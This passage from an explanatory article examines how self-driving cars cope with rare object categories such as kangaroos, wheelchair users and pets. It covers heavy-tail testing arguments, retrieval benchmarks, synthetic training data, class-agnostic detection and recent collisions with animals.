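A random sample from the new location avoids much of the problem. If 30 of 1,000 encounters near Canberra involved kinds missing from the Swedish data, the estimated share of such encounters there would be 3 percent. Engineers could then apply the Good–Turing estimate to the kinds seen once in the Australian sample to judge how much that sample had missed.

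### The heavy-tail argument against counting miles

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the distance self-driving cars have driven may by itself reveal very little about their safety, though developers often cite it as evidence. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000, each a thousand times rarer.

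| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises once engineers fix those kinds | Far more, with few or no kinds left | 1.01 million |

If surprises occur at random, the share of kinds that a fleet has met after T miles is

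1 − e^(−T/m)

where m is the average distance between encounters with one kind. For a billion miles and an m of 100 billion, this is about 1 percent. The engineers would have fixed around 1,000 problems and made the car barely safer. Koopman uses "heavy tail" for the second world, in which the rare events are so numerous that their combined risk remains large.

These figures are hypothetical, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. The Good–Turing estimate could help an operator find out which case applies to its fleet. Both fleets would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would have occurred exactly once, so the next one would probably be familiar. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would have occurred exactly once, and the next surprise would have a 99 percent chance of being a new kind.

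Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that common objects can also surprise a self-driving car. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one. The car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but if the person is a worker, it should wait until they turn the sign. Koopman also recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

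### The reply from fleet data

People who rely on fleet data answer that a large fleet can collect the rare events, especially if it prioritises unusual miles. Nexar's *The Miles That Matter* argues that a mile that the car flags as unusual can be worth thousands of ordinary ones. Nexar sells driving data, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the basic point is sound, because labelling a million miles of empty motorway would do little to help a detector recognise strollers.

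Flagging saves storage and annotation, but it doesn't make rare events happen more often. In Koopman's second world, a fleet would have to drive 69 billion miles to meet half of the kinds of surprise, which is out of reach for a small test fleet. Two million customer cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in about three and a half years. Even if engineers then fixed every problem they found, the distance between surprises would only double, to 2 million miles.

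A stronger reply is that one fix can cover several kinds of surprise. A detector that learns to recognise a fallen sofa may also recognise a fallen wardrobe, whereas Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix helps with only one kind. The ReactBench-AD tests give this some support, since retraining improved one model's reactions even to objects missing from its new training data. Koopman partly accepted the point in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), writing that it would help to generalise from observed events to classes of unusual situations.

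It is unclear how far such learning carries over, and it may fail even for a known problem. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Chang, Shen and colleagues, who include researchers at NVIDIA, argue that fixing errors as they appear gets steadily less productive because the remaining errors are harder to collect. They recommend also designing tests for likely future failures.

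Koopman thinks developers have to catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, but not every one. He doubts that robotaxi companies have caught enough yet.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a detector's failure to recognise an unfamiliar road sign. It separates scenarios developers know about from those they don't. According to Abrecht and colleagues, developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. They must also monitor cars in use to check their estimate of this risk and identify new ones.

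Under the standard, the training and test data should also approximate the real world well. Sahu and Carlan point out that the standard gives no practical guidance on how to collect such data.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, which could remind a team of an object it had forgotten. It doesn't require a specific number of test miles or a minimum coverage score.

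ISO/PAS 8800 is the most specific about data, but it too leaves developers to define the input space the data must cover and decide how many examples are enough.

Researchers have not settled on how much coverage is enough. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) proposes separate measures for how well the test scenarios cover the operational design domain and how well they cover the recorded driving data. It argues that 100 percent coverage is not always practical or necessary, and leaves suitable thresholds to future work.

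It also leaves open how to measure whether the operational design domain itself matches the conditions a car actually meets.

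## How are examples of a missing category found and added?

When a training set is found to lack wheelchair users or kangaroos, the easiest place to look for examples is the developer's own recordings. Test cars record far more than annotators ever label, so the recordings may include objects missing from the training set. If they contain too few examples, engineers can generate artificial ones or start from a model that has already learned about the object from other data. They then retrain the detector and test it again on both the old categories and the new one.

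### Searching by words or by example

Early searches relied on rules. According to VentureBeat, a Waymo engineer looking for e-scooter riders might have asked for objects of a certain height moving at 0 to 20 miles per hour, but the results were often too broad, since joggers would also match. Waymo replaced these searches with a tool called Content Search, which looks for objects that resemble an example picture, belong to a very narrow category or have particular text on them (Waymo, 2020).

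Many newer searches use shared embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents meaning, like those Barzamini and Rahimi used to compare captions with topics. With shared embeddings, one model produces vectors for both images and text. Developers train the model on a huge number of captioned pictures until each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector. The vector for "person in a wheelchair" should then be close to the vectors for images of wheelchair users, even if no driving dataset has that label.

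The software computes a vector for every recorded image once and stores it. When an engineer types a query, the software turns the words into a vector and ranks the images by cosine similarity. Real vectors often have a thousand numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), an image at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and ranks above an image at (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.6. These vectors all have a length of 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product. An engineer can also search with a few example images by averaging their vectors.

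When a single vector represents a whole street scene, a distant wheelchair user may barely affect it. Some models therefore produce a vector for each small patch of the image, and the software ranks each image by its best-matching patch.

### How well the search works

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) tested such searches on 423,798 images from 11 existing datasets, including nuScenes, KITTI and EuroCity Persons. Annotators spent eight months looking through every image for 90 rare categories. At more than a minute per image, this took over 7,000 hours.

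The 344,966 training and validation images contain about 513,000 boxes, divided very unevenly among categories. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, Mostipak reports roughly 125,000 traffic cones but only 32 firefighters, 14 donkeys and 6 medical personnel. The donkeys appear in just nine images. Embacher and colleagues use the other 79,000 or so images as the test set and keep their labels private.

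They score a search in two ways. R-precision is the share of relevant images among the first K results, where K is the number of relevant images in the whole set. Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant image and averages those values:

AP = (1/K) × Σ r(k)/k

The sum runs over the ranks k at which a relevant image appears, and r(k) is the number of relevant images in the first k results. Suppose four images show a wheelchair and the search places them 1st, 3rd, 8th and 20th. Two of the first four results are relevant, so R-precision is 0.5. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/8 + 4/20) / 4, or 0.56.

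The best of the eight methods was NARADIO, which compares the query with image patches. Its mean average precision was 14.3 percent when searching by text. Its mean R-precision was 17.9 percent, so if 100 images contained a typical rare object, the first 100 results would include about 18 of them. The table gives average precision for some of the categories.

| Category | NARADIO | Best of the eight methods |
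|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| Deer | 40.9 | 48.0 |
| Stroller | 19.0 | 30.6 |
| Person with sticks or crutches | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Firefighter | 7.3 | 41.5 |
| Wheelchair | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Donkey | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Scores for the rarest categories are unstable. In the validation images, three methods scored 100 percent for firefighters and another scored 3.3 percent. Those scores would fit if only one image showed firefighters, and the three methods ranked it first while the other ranked it 30th.

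Searching with five example images worked less well than searching with words, with a best score of 8.3 percent. Hand-picked examples did better than random ones with BLIP2, one of the other models, scoring 8.0 percent compared with an average of 5.4 percent.

Many wrong results were close in meaning to the query. Among NARADIO's first 50 results for "cow", the supplement to *SearchAD* (2026) reports 23 images with cows and five with animal warning signs. The search for horses found ten cows and six horses. A person can discard an image of a road sign in a second, so these errors take time to remove but do no lasting harm.

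Missed objects are a more serious problem, and small objects are the most likely to be missed. BLIP2 scored 13.5 percent on the largest third of objects and 1.5 percent on the smallest third. A search for kangaroos would therefore tend to return animals near the car and miss distant ones, which a car at highway speed needs to detect early.

The choice of method depends partly on search speed. BLIP2 searched the test set in 5.6 seconds, or 0.3 seconds with an index that lowered its score by 0.4 points. GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for whatever object the user names, had the best scores for strollers and deer but took 21 to 23 hours because it must reprocess the images for each query.

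The results of one search can also improve the next. After Embacher and colleagues trained BLIP2 on their labelled images, its score rose from 9.1 to 12.1 percent for text queries and from 8.0 to 11.1 percent for image queries. They still call retrieval performance unsatisfactory, but 18 relevant images in the first 100 results would greatly help a developer starting with no examples.

### Labelling what the search finds

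Annotators have to confirm each result and draw a box around the object. They also need to label every other object in the image that is on the label list. If they label only the kangaroos in a new set of images, training counts detections of the cars in the background as mistakes, and the detector learns to miss cars.

Madan, Peri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* that training sets with a few examples of each category usually have this flaw, because annotators check each image for only one category. They change the loss so that a missing label counts as evidence of absence only for categories that someone checked. Another option is to have the existing detector label the cars and annotators correct its boxes.

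The old training images also need checking, because any unlabelled kangaroos in them will train the model not to detect kangaroos. Engineers can find these animals by running the same search over the old images.

### Generated kangaroos

When few recordings exist, engineers can render the object with computer graphics. Saleh and colleagues (2018) rendered kangaroos for *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks*, a year after the news about Volvo's trouble with the animals. They animated a three-dimensional kangaroo model with motion-capture recordings of standing, walking and hopping, and placed the kangaroos in four virtual scenes with urban and highway traffic.

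Four virtual cameras, about 1.5 metres above the ground, followed the kangaroos from the front, the back and both sides at distances of 10 to 50 metres. They produced 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. The software rendered each view once with only the kangaroos and once with the background, to draw exact boxes around the kangaroos without an annotator. Saleh and colleagues then added noise to imitate a real sensor and converted the distances to colours, because the network they used worked better with strong contrasts.

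The researchers set aside 5,000 test images from virtual scenes not used in training. The paper gives the size of the training set as 12,000 images in one place and 15,000 in another. Their detector was a Faster R-CNN with 13 convolution layers, which pick out visual patterns. They compared it with a version with five convolution layers and with HOG-SVM, an older method that describes outlines with hand-designed features and passes them to a simple classifier.

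A test on real animals used more than 250 depth images of kangaroos, recorded at night with a Microsoft Kinect, a sensor made for games consoles. None of these images were used for training. The scores are average precision in percent.

| Detector | Synthetic, all views | Side | Front | Back | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOG-SVM | 54.5 | 81.1 | 59.8 | 76.6 | 20.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, 5 layers | 89.3 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 | 54.7 |
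| Faster R-CNN, 13 layers | 92.1 | 92.5 | 81.6 | 72.2 | 86.2 |

A detector that had never trained on a real kangaroo scored 86.2 on real ones, which is strong evidence that synthetic images can supply a missing category. But the five-layer network came within three points of it on the synthetic test and fell more than 30 points behind on the real one. The two would have seemed almost equally good if they had been tested only on synthetic images. The five-layer network was already much worse on front and back views in the synthetic test, but its overall score hid this, probably because most of the test images showed kangaroos from the side.

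The synthetic images included hopping animals, but the study reports scores only by viewing angle, so there is no separate score for hopping kangaroos. It also doesn't state whether any of the real kangaroos were hopping. It measured only whether the boxes were in the right place in the image, so it did not test for the kind of distance error that Volvo reported, which depth sensors avoid.

The real test was also easier than a highway because the animals were probably much closer than the 10 to 50 metres in the synthetic images. A Kinect measures depth reliably over only a few metres. The detector processed nine images per second, so a car at 100 km/h would travel about 3 metres between images.

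The same group had already tried the approach on bicyclists in *Cyclist detection in LIDAR scans using faster R-CNN and synthetic depth images* (Saleh, Hossny and colleagues, 2017). They had little lidar data on cyclists, so they trained a Faster R-CNN on generated depth images. On KITTI's real recordings, they report a 21 percent improvement in average precision over HOG-SVM. KITTI's data came from a car driving in traffic, so this is a more realistic test than the Kinect images, but HOG-SVM is a weak baseline.

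### Learning from a handful of examples

If a search turns up only ten usable images, developers can use few-shot adaptation. They start with a model already trained on a large general collection and adjust it with a few examples of each new category, often by retraining only its last layers.

Madan and colleagues tested this on the 18 categories of nuImages. They gave a detector 5, 10 or 30 examples of each category and ran every experiment with three random selections of examples. One version of the detector had trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The other had trained on COCO and two collections with many more categories. It used CLIP, a model with shared embeddings for images and text, to help name objects. The scores are average precision multiplied by 100.

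| Examples per category | COCO only, all categories | Broad training and CLIP, all categories | Broad training and CLIP, rare categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 15.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 16.1 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 4.8 |

The model's earlier training mattered far more than the number of new examples. Even the better version performed poorly on strollers, debris and other rare categories. But these results come from simple methods, and the winners of a 2024 competition on the same task beat the organisers' baseline by 23.3 points.

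With a vision-language model, a developer can name the missing object instead of providing examples of it. GroundingDINO scored 48.3 on COCO without having trained on any COCO images, while the best few-shot detector in the comparison scored 33.1 with 30 examples per category. The comparison was uneven because the rules kept the new categories out of the few-shot methods' earlier training, but a developer has no reason to follow those rules.

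Naming the object works less well when the model hasn't learned the concept. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) brings together 100 datasets of things that seldom appear in web images, such as medical scans and industrial defects. GroundingDINO scored 16 on them, compared with 49.2 on an earlier collection of more familiar objects. Fine-tuning a model on examples, which changes its internal numbers, worked better than including the examples in its instructions.

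In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) repeated the second approach with newer models on 20 of these datasets. They gave each model the category names, then added written instructions, then example images.

| Model | Names only | With instructions | With instructions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.0 |

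The example images helped Gemini slightly and made both Qwen models worse. Gare and colleagues got better results by using the images to revise the category's description. In their method, the model looks for the object in the example images, is shown its worst false alarms and misses, and rewrites the description to correct them. In one case, the model removed "black jersey" from its description of a volleyball player's action after missing a player in another colour. The rewritten descriptions, together with a second check of each box, raised the larger Qwen model's score from 11.9 to 21.6 and Gemini's from 23.8 to 26.4.

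The 20 datasets cover subjects including aerial imagery, X-rays and wildlife monitoring, and kangaroos are probably an easier case than most of what they contain. The web has many photographs of kangaroos, so a large model has already learned the animal and its name, but it has learned much less about how a kangaroo looks through a windscreen at dusk from 60 metres away.

A category's name can also mislead a model. Peri notes that "truck" on the web often means a pickup, while in driving data it may mean a semi-trailer truck. In nuImages, annotators label the cab and the trailer separately, so a model that draws one box around both loses points even though it has found the vehicle. A few examples can show the model how the dataset defines each category.

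### Losing the old categories

Training a detector on new categories can make it worse at detecting the old ones. Madan and colleagues list results for detectors that first learned 60 COCO categories and then learned 20 more from 30 examples each. A detector whose whole network was retrained scored 20.6 on the old categories and 12.5 on the new ones. Retentive R-CNN, a method designed to prevent forgetting, scored 39.3 and 13.8. The two also differ in ways unrelated to forgetting, but the gap on the old categories is large, and testing only the new categories would have missed it.

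Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing old images into the new training set. They still have to rerun the old tests and compare the results for each category, because a drop for riders would hardly change an average over all people. If the old test images contain no kangaroos, any kangaroo the detector reports in them is a false alarm. A detector that has just learned about kangaroos might, for example, mislabel large dogs as kangaroos.

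### Tests that are too easy

Near-duplicate images make a set of added examples look larger than it is. Neighbouring frames of a video show the same animal in the same place, so 600 kangaroo images may show only ten kangaroos. Embacher and colleagues noticed that some of their search results looked almost identical because several source datasets contain consecutive video frames.

If the team then splits its images at random, the same kangaroo can appear in both the training set and the test set. Braun and colleagues avoided this problem with people at red lights. Putting all the images from a drive in the same set prevents it.

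A subtler error is to take the test images from the same search as the training images. Suppose a set of recordings contains 100 kangaroos and the search finds 60 of them, mostly close and clearly visible. After retraining on images that the same search found in other recordings, the detector detects 57 of those 60 kangaroos but only 10 of the 40 that the search missed.

| Kangaroos | Present | Detected | Recall |
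|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Missed by the search | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All | 100 | 67 | 67% |

The team would report a recall of 95 percent when the true figure is 67 percent. Assigning whole drives to each set doesn't help, because the search is more likely to find the easy animals in every drive. For this reason, Embacher and colleagues had annotators inspect every image. They warn that when software preselects the scenes for a test set, the hardest examples may be left out, and recovering them requires searching the discarded images by hand.

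Few teams can spend 7,000 hours on inspection, and checking a random sample instead doesn't work when the object is very rare. Donkeys appear in about one in 38,000 of SearchAD's training and validation images, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Choosing the test drives by place and time takes less work. For kangaroos, a team could drive country roads outside Canberra for a few evenings and have people check every frame. The test would then include animals that are distant, half hidden or in mid-hop, whether or not a search model could have found them.

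## Can a car avoid an object that it cannot name?

A driver who sees a dark shape on the road brakes before working out whether it is a kangaroo or a sofa. In principle, a car could also avoid any solid object without identifying it, which might make it unnecessary to search for missing categories and label them. *LOC* (2025), a paper on describing road scenes in three dimensions, argues that detecting unknown kinds of object matters more for driving than classifying objects in detail.

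Class-agnostic detection means finding objects without naming them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World*, express it as a rule for each region of space:

object present if φ(F) > τ

Here F is the sensor data for the region, φ is a trained model that estimates how likely the region is to contain a separate object, and τ is a threshold. The rule does not use categories, so a kangaroo would not need its own label.

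Class-agnostic detection can therefore make up for some gaps in a car's label list. But a car that detects an object may still fail to avoid it. In Tempe, Uber's software tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds while its label for her kept changing, and the car still hit her.

### Aurora's generic objects

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, calls its approach "No Measurement Left Behind". According to Aurora (2021), the software first matches as many sensor readings as it can to known causes, including known road users, fixed scenery, exhaust and sensor errors. It tags whatever is left as generic objects, tracks those that move and predicts their paths without identifying them. Aurora designed the vehicle to approach these objects cautiously. In Aurora's example, a box falls off a pickup truck, the software tags it as a generic object, and the vehicle stops.

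The approach still depends partly on categories, because the software has to recognise exhaust to ignore it. Aurora notes that a vehicle might stop suddenly if it mistook a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle. In its account, Aurora does not say how often the software misses objects or stops unnecessarily.

### Clustering lidar points

The simplest class-agnostic method turns a lidar point cloud into a list of potential objects, each a cluster of points with a position and a size. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of systems that watch railway crossings, describes how the software picks out the points above the road surface and groups those that are close together.

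A common grouping method, DBSCAN, links points that have enough neighbours within a set radius and discards isolated points as noise. With a radius of half a metre, it could merge a child standing 40 centimetres from a parked car with the car. A smaller radius would separate them, but it could split or discard distant objects, whose points are further apart. *OWL* (2025) therefore adjusts the radius to the density of the points:

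r = α × (1 + β × e^(−ρ)) × r₀

Here r₀ is the starting radius, ρ is the local density, and α and β are settings. If α and β are both 1 and r₀ is 0.5 metres, the radius stays near 0.5 metres where points are dense and approaches 1 metre where they are sparse.

Small animals are difficult at any radius. Suppose a lidar has 128 beams spread evenly over a vertical angle of 45 degrees. Neighbouring beams are then about 12 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 37 centimetres apart at 60 metres. About two beams would hit a 25-centimetre-tall cat at 20 metres, and at most one would hit it at 60 metres. About four would hit a 1.5-metre-tall kangaroo at 60 metres, so clustering should work much better for kangaroos than for cats.

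Many false alarms come from ground points that the software fails to remove. *GSeg3D* (2026) reports that its ground-removal method misses more of the ground where there is low vegetation. The leftover points can form a cluster that looks like an obstacle.

Some methods avoid this by looking for clusters that move between scans. *Emergent 3D Instance Segmentation from Self-Supervised Point Transformers* (2026) points out that these methods need compute-intensive extra training to find stationary objects.

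*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset for testing whether lidar systems can find unexpected objects on the road. The team placed some of the objects, including buckets, chairs and surfboards, and others were there by chance. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score how unfamiliar each lidar point is, then used DBSCAN to group the high-scoring points into objects. The table compares this method with two earlier ones on the STU test set, in percent.

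| Method | Average precision for points | Recall for objects | Precision for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag points whose best category score is low | 1.0 | 26.1 | About 1 |
| Flag points where several models are uncertain | 5.2 | 16.8 | About 8 |
| Li and colleagues' model | 61.3 | 25.6 | About 40 |

The last column is calculated from the published recall R and F1 score using F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision. The new model greatly reduced false alarms but still found only about a quarter of the objects. Its score for points is much higher, probably because large, nearby objects account for most of the points.

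Lowering the model's threshold until it flags 95 percent of the points on unexpected objects would also make it flag 3.3 percent of ordinary points, or about 3,300 in a scan of 100,000.

### Predicting which space is occupied

An occupancy model divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts which ones are occupied. It can work from camera images alone. It usually gives each occupied voxel a category too, but the planner can avoid the voxel even if the category is wrong.

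The usual score divides the number of voxels the model correctly marks as occupied (TP) by that number plus the empty voxels it fills (FP) and the occupied ones it leaves empty (FN):

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

*ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 46.75 percent on SemanticKITTI, a dataset built on KITTI's recordings. At that score, if the model marks as many voxels occupied as really are, about 64 percent of the voxels it marks are correct.

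This score is a poor measure of how well a model detects small objects. Vegetation, road and buildings make up 69 percent of the occupied voxels, while pedestrians and bicyclists together make up 0.14 percent, so a model could miss all the pedestrians and bicyclists with almost no effect on its score. When the model also has to get the category right, it scores 66.2 percent for road, 27.6 percent for cars and only 2.8 percent for bicyclists.

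Space hidden from the camera is a likely source of false alarms. A camera cannot record what is behind a parked van, so the model has to predict what is there, and Zhang and colleagues note that several shapes may fit equally well.

Occupancy models also learn from recordings, so they can miss rare shapes. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an earlier model called SGN kept only a few scattered voxels of an unfamiliar object (a piece of clothing), while their version reconstructed it much better. A planner would not have needed the label "clothing" to avoid the object, but SGN's output would have given it almost nothing to avoid.

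### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

Anomaly detection scores each pixel in a camera image by how much it differs from the training data. Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, argues that nobody should expect a system to name something it was never trained on, but that it should at least detect which parts of a scene it cannot interpret.

Zhang and colleagues extend this to voxels. Their software compares the features of each occupied voxel with the average features of its assigned category. The anomaly score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two, so a voxel labelled "bicyclist" gets a high score if its features are unlike the bicyclist average. The software calculates three such scores and keeps the highest.

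The team tested the method on synthetic objects in a benchmark from *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) and on real objects in two STU recordings. The scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. Each distance is the farthest an alarm could be from the object and still count.

| Objects | Within 0.8 m | Within 1.0 m | Within 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 27.9 | 43.6 | 62.7 |
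| Real | 8.0 | 14.5 | 24.2 |

The score for real objects is low even with the most generous allowance. An error of more than a metre also makes it hard for a planner to steer around an object within its lane.

False alarms arise because an unfamiliar object may be harmless. Li and colleagues' lidar model correctly flags rubbish bins beside the road as unfamiliar, but a car should not brake for them.

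Anomaly detection can also miss failures that involve familiar things. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) compared two models that had learned the same task in different ways and used their disagreements to find errors. Most of these errors occurred in scenes that seemed normal.

### Learning what "unknown" looks like

An ordinary detector still misses some objects after its category names are removed. Liu and colleagues explain that this is because three-dimensional datasets label too few kinds of object. They used Segment Anything, a model that outlines things in images, to add more objects to their training data. It often outlined parts of an object separately, so they had to filter out these fragments. ORE, the detector designed to report unknown objects, also did poorly in the CODA tests.

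Assuming that a few kinds of unfamiliar object will prepare a model for all the others is another form of the subcase assumption. Li and colleagues tested this on STU's validation recordings. When they trained their model on objects left without a category, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, its average precision for points was 2.1 percent. When they trained it on artificial bumps, made by raising irregular patches of road in the lidar scans, it reached 67.1 percent. Training on both the bumps and the uncategorized objects, but treating the latter as only probably unfamiliar, increased it to 74.2 percent.

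This is good evidence that training on varied shapes can prepare a model for objects missing from its training data. But the bumps all rise from the road, so training on them might help less with a kangaroo in mid-hop.

### What a name adds

Suppose a car detects a roadside object that it cannot name and will reach in two seconds. The object might be a plastic bag, a child or a kangaroo. Before the car arrives, it could travel a distance equal to its speed multiplied by two seconds. The speeds in the table are assumptions.

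| Object | Speed | Distance in 2 seconds | Suitable response if it enters the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag in the wind | 5 m/s | 10 m | Drive over it if braking would be dangerous |
| Running child | 3 m/s | 6 m | Brake as hard as necessary |
| Hopping kangaroo | 7 m/s | 14 m | Brake, and allow for a change of direction |

A car might drive into a child if it treated every object it could not name as a bag. If it treated them all as kangaroos, it would have to slow down for any bag within 14 metres of its path.

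Measuring an object's speed helps a car avoid it, but does not replace knowing what the object is. *AevaScenes* (2026) presents recordings from a type of lidar that measures the speed of every point in a single scan. This lidar measures only movement towards or away from the sensor, which is v × cos θ for an object moving at speed v and at an angle θ to the line between the object and the sensor. For a kangaroo crossing at right angles to that line, the result is zero. A tracker can work out the sideways movement from several scans, but a child standing at the kerb has no speed to measure until they run.

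The name also affects whether the car should brake. Braking makes sense if

p × H > B

where p is the probability that the object is dangerous to hit, H is the harm from hitting it if it is, and B is the expected harm from braking. On an empty street, B is close to zero, so a car can brake for almost anything. In fast traffic, B is much larger. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, mentions two Teslas that stopped in American traffic lanes in October 2025 and were hit from behind, in two fatal crashes. Whatever made them stop, the crashes show why a car cannot safely brake for every bag. The objection to testing by category is therefore much stronger for slow city driving than for motorways.

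A car may need to leave more room when passing a child or bicyclist than when passing a bin. If the car detects only an unnamed cluster of points, its planner lacks the information needed to set that distance.

### Cats, dogs and ducks

Small animals are a good test of class-agnostic detection, since a car does not need to know that an object is a cat to avoid it.

On 27 October 2025, shortly before midnight, a driverless Waymo killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a San Francisco shop. Witnesses said the cat had sat in front of the car for several seconds. Security footage described in December by the local news site Mission Local (2025) shows the cat under the car for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. A woman crouched by the front tyre and tried to get the cat out, and the car left within seconds of her stepping back. The footage contradicts Waymo's statement that the cat "darted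 under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, 2025).

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence" and immediately forget anything that goes underneath them. She said a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under the car and known it was still there. Her explanation fits the footage, but Waymo did not respond to requests for the car's own video, so there is no public evidence of whether the car ever detected the cat.

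Another Waymo later hit a small dog in San Francisco at about 8 pm, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*. The owners reportedly could not afford treatment and had the dog put down. Waymo argued that both animals appeared suddenly and from difficult angles, according to the Swedish news site Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*.

In spring 2026, a self-driving Avride car killed a duck near a lake in Austin, Texas. A resident said the car did not slow down at all (Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). Avride confirmed that the car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel (The Machine Record, *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over and killed*). The company replayed the scene in simulation and stopped using some streets near the lake.

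Difficulty spotting pets after dark has limited the operating hours of Tesla's robotaxis. In early October 2026, Elon Musk announced that the robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 pm instead of 10 pm. He said the main remaining problem was detecting pets at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac", so that the cars would not hit them. Potter explains in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that cameras need light and contrast to separate an animal from the road. Waymo's cars, which also have lidar and radar, run all night.

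About a week later, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and promoted a Tesla update for detecting animals at night, according to *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* (Price, 2026). These remarks and a handful of collisions are not enough to judge either company's record, because a fair comparison would need the number of animals each fleet encountered.

### Too dark, too unfamiliar or too late

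A collision with a small animal can have at least three causes. The sensors may not have recorded a usable signal from the animal. The software may have received a usable signal but, because of its training data, failed to recognise the animal as an object. Or the animal may have appeared too late for the car to stop. Engineers can distinguish these causes by checking when the animal first appears in the raw recordings and when the software first reports it.

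Whether an object appeared too late depends on the stopping distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. At 27 km/h, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 4 metres. A driver who needs one second to react travels 7.5 metres before braking. Neither a person nor an automated system could stop for an object that appears 3 metres ahead, but a system that reacts almost instantly could stop for one at 6 metres, and a person could not.

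In January 2026, a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Autonet's *Waymov robotaksi lagano udario dijete u blizini škole, istraga je u tijeku* reports that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a human driver would have hit the child at about 22.5 km/h. Federal investigators are examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school area. At 15 km/h, braking would have taken only 1.2 metres, so an object can appear too late to avoid partly because the car was going too fast.

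| Case | Most likely cause | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pets and Tesla's robotaxis at night | Sensing, because of low contrast | How often the cars detect animals in the dark |
| KitKat | Sensing, if the car had no view underneath, or failure to remember the cat | The car's own recordings |
| Dog in San Francisco | Late appearance, by Waymo's account | How far away the dog was when it came into view |
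| Duck in Austin | Unknown | Whether the software detected the duck |
| Child in Santa Monica | Late appearance | Whether the car should have been going slower |

None of these cases clearly shows a lack of training examples. More labelled examples of cats would not help a car that cannot detect what is underneath it, though remembering that a cat went there might.

Musk disputes that Tesla's problem lies in its sensors. In a reply quoted in *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק*, from the Israeli business newspaper Globes, he wrote that visible-light cameras can see very well in the dark if AI analyses the photon counts. If he is right, better software or more night-time training data could solve the problem. Tesla could test this by recording cats on dark roads with its cameras and a lidar at the same time, then checking whether the camera data contains enough information to find the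 cats that the lidar detects.
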